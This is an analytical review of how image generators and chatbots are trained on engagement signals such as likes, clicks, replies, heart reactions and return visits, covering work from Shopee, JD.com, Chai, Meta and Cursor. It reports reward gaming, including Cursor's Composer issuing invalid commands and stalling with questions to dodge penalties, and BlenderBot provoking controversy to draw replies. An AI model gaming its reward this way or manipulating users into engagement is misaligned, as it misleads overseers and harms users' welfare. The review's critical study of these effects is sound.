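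A like is a deliberate reaction, closer to a thumbs-up than to a click. But Twitter's data interface gave the team the number of likes on a tweet and not how many people had seen it, so a high count may only mean that more people saw the tweet. Rescaling likes within an account doesn't fix this if the account gained followers over the years. Likes also apply to the whole tweet, including its text, and every picture in a tweet got the same credit.

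The reward model, EngageNet, is a vision-language model that predicts the rescaled number of likes from a picture, the company's name, the date, a description, and a list of colours. To stop it from relying too much on the text, Khurana and colleagues added about 120,000 false examples in which they combined a popular tweet with an unrelated picture and gave the pair a low score.

EngageNet's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with likes on images it hadn't trained on. Without the company and the date as inputs, the correlation fell to 0.45. Based on the squares of these correlations, the full model accounted for about 38% of the variation in likes and the reduced one for about 20%, so roughly half of EngageNet's predictive power depended on knowing which company had posted the image and when.

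A generator can't change the company or the date, so when Stable Diffusion draws several pictures for the same brief, the reward model has to rank them by their appearance alone. A correlation measured across hundreds of brands and several years doesn't show how well it can do that. The closest test was a survey in which people chose between pictures that different generators had drawn from the same description. They agreed with EngageNet 64% of the time, but the team had picked three generators with clearly different ratings, so people may just have been recognising the better generator.

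### Steering Stable Diffusion towards likes

Khurana and colleagues tried three ways of using these data. The simplest changes only the prompt. The system searches the captions of well-liked images for the one closest in meaning to the original prompt. If the two are similar enough, the caption replaces the prompt. For example, a living room with a couch and a coffee table might become a living room with large windows. On prompts from poorly liked tweets, this raised predicted engagement by about 10.5% on average across 13 generators. The paper gives 12.4%, but that average includes a 38% gain for real photographs. Some of the gain may come from drawing a more popular scene than the one the user asked for.

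Another method, fine-tuning, continues Stable Diffusion's ordinary training but uses only well-liked images, much as a developer might teach it a drawing style. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which treats each noise-removal step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

The reinforcement learning used two rewards. One was the number of likes EngageNet predicted. For the other, a "design" reward, software listed the colours and objects in a picture, and a language model trained on the tweets estimated how probable each word of that list was for a well-liked image. The reward was the sum of these probabilities, so a busier picture could score higher just because it had more to list.

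These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from well-liked tweets. The aesthetic score is a separate model's estimate of how attractive a picture is.

| Training | Predicted engagement (0–100) | Change | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | | 5.20 |
| Fine-tuning on well-liked images | 62.0 | +10.5% | 4.81 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted likes | 58.3 | +3.8% | 5.18 |
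| Reinforcement learning on the design reward | 57.9 | +3.2% | 5.25 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain in predicted engagement and the only clear drop in aesthetic score. The tuned generator's pictures scored below the 5.10 average for real photographs from well-liked tweets, the kind of photographs it had learned from. Copying plainer pictures therefore can't fully explain the drop.

It is doubtful whether people would have liked the new pictures more. The predicted engagement comes from a version of EngageNet that Khurana and colleagues had trained on all their data, including the test set. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with actual likes, but this was measured on images whose likes were in its training data. It had also learned to give high scores to the photographs they used for fine-tuning, so a generator that copied the look of those photographs would probably score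 well even if people didn't like its pictures. No live audience saw the tuned generators' pictures, and the survey covered only generators without this training.

The result also depends on how the images are scored. When the team used the design reward, the fine-tuned generator did worse than untuned Stable Diffusion, scoring 239 points against 243 on prompts from well-liked tweets. *Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, used a similar reward and concluded that training on popular images alone makes a generator perform worse.

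Using a better generator increased predicted engagement more than any of this training did. On prompts from poorly liked tweets, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 43.1, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 50.7 without any engagement training. Training on stated preferences also seemed to help. SDXL, another larger model, scored 49.1, and a version tuned on people's choices between pictures scored 51.4. This was a 4.6% gain, compared with 3.7% for reinforcement learning on predicted likes with the older model, but the comparison is loose because the starting models differed.

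Khurana and colleagues also report, as a side effect of training, that the tuned generator had begun to use persuasion strategies common in marketing, such as appeals to social identity. Their evidence is five pairs of example pictures, from prompts such as a melted chocolate bar and a close-up of white sneakers, and they didn't count how often it happened. But it is a plausible result of learning from company tweets, most of which are meant to promote something. A user who asks such a generator for a picture of sneakers may get something closer to an advertisement.

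### Shopee's training loop

Shopee, an online marketplace, had already tested a click-trained image generator on real shoppers. *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, CG4CTR, which finds the product in a seller's photograph, keeps those pixels, and redraws only the background. The researchers warn that without this restriction, the system might turn shoes into socks.

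A "prompt model" first chooses words for the background based on the product and the group of users who will see it. Stable Diffusion generates ten images from those words, and a reward model trained on past clicks predicts the click-through rate of each. Stable Diffusion then trains on the five images with the highest predictions, and the prompt model learns to favor the words that describe these five over the words that describe the rest. This form of rejection sampling repeats for several rounds, with the two models updated in turn.

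Yang and colleagues tested the generated pictures in five categories, including women's shoes and travel. Compared with the sellers' original images, the click-through rate was 4.2% higher before the loop began, 8.1% higher after five rounds and 10.4% higher after ten. Revenue was 9.7% higher at the end. Without information about users, the gain in click-through rate was only 7.2%.

The results have no confidence intervals, and the comparison gave the new system an advantage. Sellers' originals often had plain backgrounds, which may be easy to improve on. The display method also mostly showed whichever picture was doing best and occasionally tried others, so part of the gain probably came from having several pictures to choose from.

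### Mismatched backgrounds at JD.com

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIG, a similar system built by JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Its prompt model, a vision-language model, takes the product's photograph and details and writes a description of a suitable background. Stable Diffusion then draws that background around the unchanged product. The researchers tuned only the prompt model because they found that changing the description affected the picture much more than tuning Stable Diffusion did.

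CAIG's reward model takes two ads for the same product, placed side by side, and predicts which one had the higher click-through rate (CTR). It was trained on 1.15 million pairs. Each training image needed only 50 impressions, which at a CTR of 2% means one click on average, so many of the labels must have been close to arbitrary. Test pairs needed at least 1,000 impressions per image and a CTR difference of more than 5%. The reward model correctly identified the ad with the higher CTR in 58.6% of 1,528 test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 61%. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o were right about half the time, which is chance level.

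To train the prompt model, the system wrote two background descriptions for a product and generated an image from each. The reward model selected the image more likely to win, and DPO made the prompt model more likely to produce that image's description. The team repeated this for five epochs, or passes, over about 32,000 product samples.

Chen and colleagues also asked advertising professionals to check whether the backgrounds suited the products. Mismatches included a winter coat on a tropical beach and a washing machine next to an enormous bottle of detergent. The share of suitable backgrounds fell from 84.2% before DPO to 59.7% after five epochs.

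According to the researchers, the prompt model reuses whatever earns a high reward. If energetic, sporty backgrounds attract clicks for running shoes, the model may start putting them behind cosmetics. The reward model could in principle give these pictures low scores, because it also receives the product's title and category. But it learned from ads that had run, and probably few of those showed cosmetics against sporty backgrounds. Training had moved the generator towards pictures unlike those the reward model had learned from, which is a common cause of over-optimisation.

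To limit the problem, Chen and colleagues added a "product-centric" loss. Write $x$ for the product's photograph and details, $\tilde{x}$ for an altered version of them, and $y_w$ for the description that the reward model preferred. As before, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PCPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid \tilde{x})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid \tilde{x})}\right)$$

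Ordinary DPO compares two descriptions of one product, while this loss compares the same description given correct and incorrect product information. The researchers made the incorrect version by hiding 75% of the product's photograph or by swapping in text from another product. They added this loss to the DPO loss.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of "a sunlit running track" for a pair of running shoes. If it also doubles that probability when the text describes face cream, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. If the probability for face cream doesn't change, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss therefore falls only if the model links the running track to the shoes rather than using it for every product.

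With this loss, 79.8% of backgrounds still suited their products after five epochs, much better than 59.7% but still down from 84.2%. One likely reason for the decline is that the loss doesn't measure whether a background is suitable. It makes the description depend on the product, but the reward model still determines what the description is. If the reward model scores a beach highest for a winter coat, the new loss will tie the beach more closely to that coat.

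JD.com then tested the images for a week across 44 product categories and more than 10 million impressions. CAIG's images had a click-through rate (CTR) 7.4% higher than images from its own prompt model before any training on clicks. With plain DPO, the gain was 5.7%. In a separate A/B test with more than 60 million impressions, adding CAIG's images raised CTR by 2%.

Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the test's 10 million impressions were split evenly among its five methods and the CTR was about 2%, the interval for the 1.7-point advantage over plain DPO would be roughly 0.3 to 3.1 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the display method didn't split traffic evenly and clicks on the same product aren't independent. The product-centric loss did much better than plain DPO for beauty products (9.5% against 3.7%) but worse for digital products (3.2% against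 5.8%).

The live test couldn't show whether shoppers minded the mismatched backgrounds, because staff had checked every picture and let only matching ones go online. The 5.7% gain for plain DPO therefore applies only to the pictures that passed. A company that skipped this check might see CTR fall, or rise as puzzled shoppers clicked to find out what the ad was selling. The researchers warn that unsuitable backgrounds can mislead people and make shopping worse. They discovered the problem by asking professionals.

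### Editing ads with real clicks

A later JD.com team, which included several of CAIG's researchers, questioned two parts of this approach. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they point out that DPO penalises everything in a losing picture, including features that may have helped it. They also considered a reward model with about 58% accuracy too unreliable. Their system, ECC, edits existing ads instead of drawing new backgrounds, and learns from the clicks the edited ads receive.

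The researchers first looked for ad features associated with a high click-through rate (CTR). A vision-language model labelled more than 550,000 ads on 51 attributes, such as the camera angle, the number of text blocks and whether a human model was present. After dropping 14 attributes that were hard to label or redundant, they tested the rest against CTR, rescaled within each product. They tested each attribute alone and then used a second test that allowed attributes to interact. They kept 28 attributes, making some adjustments by hand. Text effects and background colour were among the strongest predictors.

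These are only correlations. With so many ads, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and a designer who chooses a good colour may also write better copy. ECC uses the attributes only as a source of ideas for edits. GPT-5.5 compared a weaker and a stronger ad for the same product, guided by the 28 attributes, and wrote suggestions for improving the weaker one. A smaller prompt model learned from about 100,000 of these examples to suggest edits without seeing the stronger ad.

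The prompt model then proposed several sets of edits for each ad, and an image editor carried them out. Staff reviewed the results, and JD.com showed the approved ones to shoppers. For each original ad, the edits that led to a higher CTR became the preferred example and those with a lower CTR the rejected one. This produced 68,704 pairs for DPO.

Zhang and colleagues found that plain DPO paid too much attention to the order in which the edits appeared. Changing the background and then shortening the text should give the same ad as doing it the other way round. They therefore shuffled the edits in each preferred suggestion $y_w$ to make a copy $\tilde{y}_w$, and penalised any difference between the model's average log-probabilities per word fragment:

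$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\left(\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(\tilde{y}_w \mid x)}{|\tilde{y}_w|}\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original ad with the instruction to improve it, $|y_w|$ is the suggestion's length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The team compared edited ads with the originals in a one-week test with about 20 million impressions. The same image editor carried out every method's suggestions.

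| Source of the suggestions | Change in CTR |
|---|---|
| CAIG | +0.20% |
| Prompt model with plain DPO | +0.68% |
| Prompt model with DPO and shuffled training examples | +1.29% |
| GPT, without click training | +3.25% |
| Gemini, without click training | +5.52% |
| ECC | +6.86% |

The new test used a different baseline from the earlier one, so it doesn't show that CAIG's 7.4% gain had vanished. Chen and colleagues measured that gain against their own system before click training, while the new test compared CAIG with ads that were already running. CAIG's untrained version may have performed well below those ads. The new test also passed CAIG's suggestions to an image editor that CAIG wasn't designed for. Similarly, Shopee's 10.4% gain was measured against sellers' photographs, so it doesn't show that Shopee's system was better than either of JD.com's.

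Most of ECC's improvement in clicks seems to have been possible without training on them, since Gemini, a general-purpose model that had not learned from JD.com's clicks, achieved about four-fifths of it. Under the same rough assumptions as for CAIG, the interval for ECC's 1.34-point lead over Gemini would only just exclude zero. ECC's prompt model is small, however, so it may be cheaper to run.

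One extra term in the loss raised the gain from 0.68% to 6.86%, which is a surprisingly large change. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the prompt model performed before DPO. If its gain was already 5% or 6%, plain DPO had damaged it and the new term mostly prevented the damage. If its gain was near zero, the model learned a great deal from the clicks. The published results fit both explanations, but click data would be much more valuable under the second.

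ECC avoided the loss of visual quality that Khurana and colleagues found with fine-tuning. On average across four automated measures of image quality, its ads ranked above the originals and those from every other method in that comparison. But staff reviewers again removed pictures whose background didn't suit the product. ECC's training pairs came from ads that had passed this review, so the model couldn't learn from clicks to avoid such backgrounds either.

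The team also tested whether models could pick the ad with the higher CTR from two ads for the same product. A model trained for the task was right 58.5% of the time when given only the images and 59.6% when also given the 28 attributes. GPT and Gemini were right slightly less than half the time, even though their suggestions had improved real ads. Perhaps they are good at fixing obvious faults, such as a cluttered layout, but can't predict which of two reasonable ads will get more clicks.

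Systems that estimate clicks without observing any call for caution. *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers bid for prominence within a single generated picture. AI models score how likely each product is to attract a click, based on features such as its visibility and how naturally it fits the scene. The scores agreed strongly with ten trained annotators' judgements of 1,000 images. But this only tests agreement with people's opinions about clicking, since nobody had the chance to click.

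### AI image and video feeds

Outside advertising, Midjourney is a known example of learning from behaviour, as it uses people's choices among several pictures. Feeds of AI-generated videos could supply far more data. Meta has one called Vibes, and *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced an app that OpenAI launched alongside its video generator.

A feed of this kind has two parts that could learn from viewers. A ranking system chooses which existing video to show next, and a generator makes new videos when users ask for them. Watch time is an obvious signal for ranking. Using it to train the generator would be a further step, similar to what JD.com did with ads. It is unclear whether Meta or OpenAI has done so, and outsiders can't tell from the feed, because ranking alone would make it adapt to its viewers.

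Viewing data could also reach the generator indirectly. A company that trained its next model on the most-watched videos from its feed would in effect be repeating Khurana and colleagues' fine-tuning on well-liked images, even without a reward model. Users may have a similar influence when they copy the prompts behind popular videos.

OpenAI has since closed its Sora app and lists the product as unavailable from 26 April 2026. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) goes on to claim that OpenAI ended Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary says that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* also describes the closure as part of a wider cut to projects that needed a lot of server capacity. The closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI found the feed too engaging.

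In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes tools for filmmakers, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The two sides hadn't agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model itself.

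## Chatbots trained on replies, reactions and return visits

People who use a chatbot write back to it, while people who see an advertisement can only click on it or ignore it. Chatbot logs therefore record whether users answered, how much they wrote, whether they came back the next day and often what they thought of the last reply. In 2023, two teams published experiments with these signals. Meta later applied similar ideas to products with millions of users.

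### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company tuned its chatbot for engagement. They started with a version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations led to bland replies. They then trained a much smaller reward model to choose between GPT-J's replies.

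Their main reward treats a reply as engaging if the user goes on to send at least $K$ more messages. In a conversation with $N$ replies, the label for reply number $i$ is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last $K$ replies before a user leaves count as bad. In live tests, $K=2$ worked better than $K=1$, and larger values brought no further gain. The label is crude, since people also leave for reasons unrelated to the replies.

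The reward model learned to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it. For each new message, GPT-J wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method, called rejection sampling, left GPT-J unchanged.

The researchers also tried a label based on the app's retry button, which lets users ask for a different reply. A reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button. In a 30-day A/B test, they gave new users one of three reward models or none:

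| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted only whether the user would continue lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The paper gives margins of about 4.5 points for the retention figures. If these are standard errors, the gap between +12.1% and +24.7% is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between +24.7% and +30.3% could easily be due to chance. It isn't clear why the retry label did better, because all three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount.

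More training data helped more than a larger reward model. Ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added about 5. Since the examples came from ordinary use, this favours companies that already have many users. Star ratings were less useful. Users gave 84% of rated replies the top mark of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

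A few very long conversations can swing the average conversation length. Half of the app's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500. The researchers therefore left out conversations of more than 100 messages. This made the length figures steadier, but they don't show how the reward affected the longest conversations, where compulsive use would be most likely to appear. Length also depends on things other than the writing, since adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

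The abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the paper's text and tables is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The paper also seems unfinished, with an "X" in place of several numbers.

### Which signals made BlenderBot worse

Chai's experiments measured how users behaved but not how the replies changed. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined replies from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They had 3.1 million of its replies, along with what users wrote next.

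The researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal, such as whether the user replied, wrote at least 20 words, or wrote something joyful. They used each classifier to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, and a language model checked 200 replies per signal for unwanted traits. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

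| Signal | Crowdworkers' net preference | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, joyfully | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Net preference is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Choosing replies by whether the user would answer gave no improvement and produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into writing one more message.

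With samples this small, some of the differences may be due to chance. The increase in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and the increase in unfriendly ones falls well short. The evidence that rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies is stronger.

The "user replied" signal may also have been too easy to satisfy. Its classifier gave ordinary BlenderBot replies an average score of 0.96 out of 1, so the candidate replies often had almost equal scores. The researchers tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but couldn't get the accuracy above 60% and dropped the idea. This fits Chai's finding that counting more than two later messages didn't help. A single reply probably has little influence on what happens ten messages later.

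Rewarding joy would push a chatbot towards changing the subject when a user has just lost a parent, because that user is unlikely to answer joyfully, however good the reply is. Pang and colleagues make the related point that avoiding controversy could prevent people from discussing injustice or other serious matters.

### Meta's "love" reaction

Users of Meta's general-purpose assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Users give this rating in the moment, and only about one reply in 1,000 receives it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train the assistant.

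They chose the heart over the thumbs-up because it was more strongly associated with retention, defined as using the assistant again 8 to 14 days after the first visit. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day. But enjoying the assistant may lead people both to leave hearts and to come back, so training it to collect more hearts won't necessarily make anyone return. The A/B results cover hearts but not retention.

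The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. The researchers trained it on a million examples,AND raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Each example had a single reply rather than a pair of replies to the same prompt. To test whether this reduced accuracy, the researchers split up the pairs in an existing preference dataset and trained on the separate replies. Accuracy fell by only about 3%.

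Han and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. One came from annotators' judgements of helpfulness, another from annotators' judgements of safety, and the third was P[Love]. Each reward had its own set of prompts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for P[Love].

| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
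|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat every message as independent even though one user may leave many hearts.

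The researchers describe the fall in helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%, but a percentage change in a reward model's score means little because only differences between scores matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original assistant's reply about 56% of the time. This loss is modest on average but could be larger on some questions. The researchers also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

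People often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the highest weight on love, the assistant sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. BlenderBot, by contrast, sought information more often when the reward was a reply from the user. Engagement signals can therefore lead a chatbot to prolong a conversation or to end it.

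The assistant's tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. Both replies ask whether the user would like to talk about it, but the original ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the one with the higher love score ends by saying that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. Some users would prefer the second ending, but it does less to encourage them to explain what is wrong.

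P[Love] had looked reliable before this experiment. Across ten earlier models, each model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions it received. But the team hadn't trained those models to score well on P[Love]. When the team trained models to do so, the predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, while actual love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%.

### How Meta built CharacterFlywheel

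Meta also lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed in live service up to April 2025.

After the launch, each new version began with conversations from the live product. The team filtered these for privacy and safety and removed near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% had to be the first turn of a conversation. The team also balanced languages, regions, conversation lengths and people's reasons for chatting.

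Annotators then read these conversations, or chatted with a character themselves, and ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some poor replies. The team filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies higher just for being longer or having more emojis.

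The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of what was engaging, not from users' behaviour or their statements of what they wanted. The team preferred these rankings because data on users' behaviour remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

Annotators often disagreed about what was engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Reward models trained on their judgements matched unanimous choices 71% to 73% of the time, but matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. Rankings also varied between batches. Reward models were right only about 50% to 60% of the time on batches collected after their training data, so the team kept adding new rankings.

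Predictions of users' behaviour were used only to choose training examples, because a model could exploit their biases. One such prediction was p(continue), the probability that the user will send another message within ten minutes.

Training began with rejection sampling, in which the team kept the best reply to each prompt only if its reward passed a minimum. Some of these replies came from models with 405 billion parameters. The smaller deployed model, Llama 3.1 70B, then learned to imitate the chosen replies, along with examples of safe behaviour, image requests and some of Llama's original training data. A small round of DPO followed, mainly to fix urgent problems with safety and style.

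The team applied reinforcement learning last, starting with online DPO, which builds new preference pairs from the model's current replies. It later switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several replies to one prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how its score compares with the others. In an A/B test, GRPO raised engagement breadth, a measure of how many people use the product and how often, by 1.5% over online DPO.

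Taking prompts from conversations with the latest version rather than older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, by 10.6%. The team considered concentrating on prompts where replies got low rewards, but longer conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, and this selection would have given romantic and other role-play prompts four times their normal share. It instead looked for prompts where the rewards of different replies varied most.

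In reinforcement learning, the model wrote only the next reply to a fixed conversation, so the reward couldn't depend on what the user actually said next or whether the conversation went well. Users' behaviour influenced the model more directly through A/B tests, which the team used to compare new versions and training methods.

### Engagement breadth and depth

The A/B tests lasted a week, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. For user $i$ on day $d$, let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if the user engaged with the product and 0 otherwise. If a group has $n$ users and the test covers $|\mathcal{D}|$ days, then

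$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}$$

This is the average share of days on which users engaged. For depth, let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement over the week, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i}$$

Depth is the average total among people who engaged at all. Meta doesn't specify whether the total counts messages, minutes or something else.

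Depth leaves out people who didn't engage, so it can rise even if nobody uses the product more. If 25 people in the control group send two messages each, another 25 send ten each, and everyone else sends none, depth is six messages. If a new version drives away all the light users and changes nothing for the others, depth rises to ten. Breadth would fall, so anyone comparing the versions needs to read the two measures together.

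Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. The exception was version 12, which the team had optimized too heavily for high rewards. Multiplying these gains together would not give a reliable total, because part of the effect in a one-week test may be novelty that soon wears off.

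Images accounted for some of the increase. In version 9, users could ask a character for an image, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, characters began sending images without being asked. The language model determined when an image would enrich the conversation and wrote a prompt for a separate image generator. Breadth rose by another 2.1%, but version 10 included other improvements, so the effect of the unrequested images alone is unknown.

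The characters also became better at following their creators' instructions. In mildly challenging test chats, the share of replies that violated a character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, it fell less, from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15. Meta reports that general instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, but the Llama model it started from already scored 87.5%, so the gain mostly recovered an ability that earlier versions had lost.

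Other abilities declined, especially in harder mathematics and one of the two coding tests. These scores compare version 7, the last before launch, with the original Llama model:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| HumanEval (programming functions) | 80.5% | 77.4% |

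These losses came before the team had large amounts of public traffic to train on. They may therefore result from specialising in social chat rather than from using engagement signals. People who chat with fictional characters may not mind if the model is worse at algebra.

Some of the changes probably helped users. For example, needless refusals in ordinary conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. But Meta didn't measure whether users were better off. A person who chats more may have found good company, or may be sleeping less and seeing fewer friends, and either would increase breadth and depth.

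### Return visits as a filter

A more recent Meta project uses return visits to decide which models to test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a chat assistant's user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Meta can't run an A/B test on every candidate model, so it first has each one answer the same 4,832 test prompts. The classifier scores the answers, and a formula combines the average score with three other facts about the candidate to predict its effect on engagement.

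The researchers checked these predictions against 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests that ran after they had finalized the formula. The classifier alone made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. The full formula made 75, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction. In the remaining cases, the A/B test found no clear effect.

All 31 reversed predictions involved models of different capability levels, and the formula corrected them mainly by accounting for that level. Between models of the same level, the classifier was right in 23 of 40 predictions and the formula in 25 of 42, which is no clear improvement. Meta mostly uses the system for same-level comparisons, between checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) or system prompts (standing instructions to the model).

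The reversals show that predicting which users will return is different from knowing which assistant will make them return. Someone planning a wedding, for example, may come back several times a day regardless of what the assistant writes.

A quick return can also mean that the first answer failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that "the optimization target is not user welfare". They recommend using the score to decide what to test, not what to release. This limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring checkpoints is a form of rejection sampling applied to whole models, and can gradually favour whatever the classifier rewards.

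### Other training on product use in 2026

Engagement signals can shape a chatbot before a conversation starts. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening questions for people to ask an assistant. In an A/B test, its suggestions got 99.5% more total clicks than the existing system's, partly because more of them passed the checks required for display.

Developers of role-play chatbots have a good reason to learn from behaviour, because users may not know how to describe what they want. MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that its most valuable insights came from what users did. Some users want a slow emotional build-up and others want a fast plot, but MiniMax notes that they rarely say which, so its model has to infer the right pace from the conversation.

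The content of a user's follow-up message can be more informative than the fact that they sent one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from this content. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4. The method learns almost nothing from the second request because it contains no information about the email. A classifier like p(continue) would count the follow-up as a success because the user kept writing.

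Programming tools offer a signal closer to endorsement, because developers can see whether the code works. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor trained its autocomplete model, which handled more than 400 million requests a day, on accepted and rejected suggestions. The company later described a similar method, in March 2026, for Composer, a model that edits code on request. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, checks it for regressions, and can release a new version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

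In A/B tests, users kept Composer's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10% faster, which may explain part of the improvement, since Chai found that even small delays affect how people behave. A kept edit is better evidence than a click, but users may also keep an edit because they haven't read it carefully.

Composer also exploited gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making far fewer edits.

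Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible for programmers, who soon notice if their code hasn't changed, but less convincing for people seeking companionship, who may enjoy every reply and only later question how much time they spent.

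## Why behaviour can differ from what users endorse

Someone who chats with a companion app until two in the morning and regrets it at breakfast can leave the same log as someone who enjoyed the evening. Developers who train on that log usually justify counting both as successes with an assumption called revealed preference. The economists Bernheim and Taubinsky describe it as the assumption that people always choose what is best for them and that unimportant details of presentation don't affect their choices. If this is true, a developer can learn what is good for people by watching them, without having to ask.

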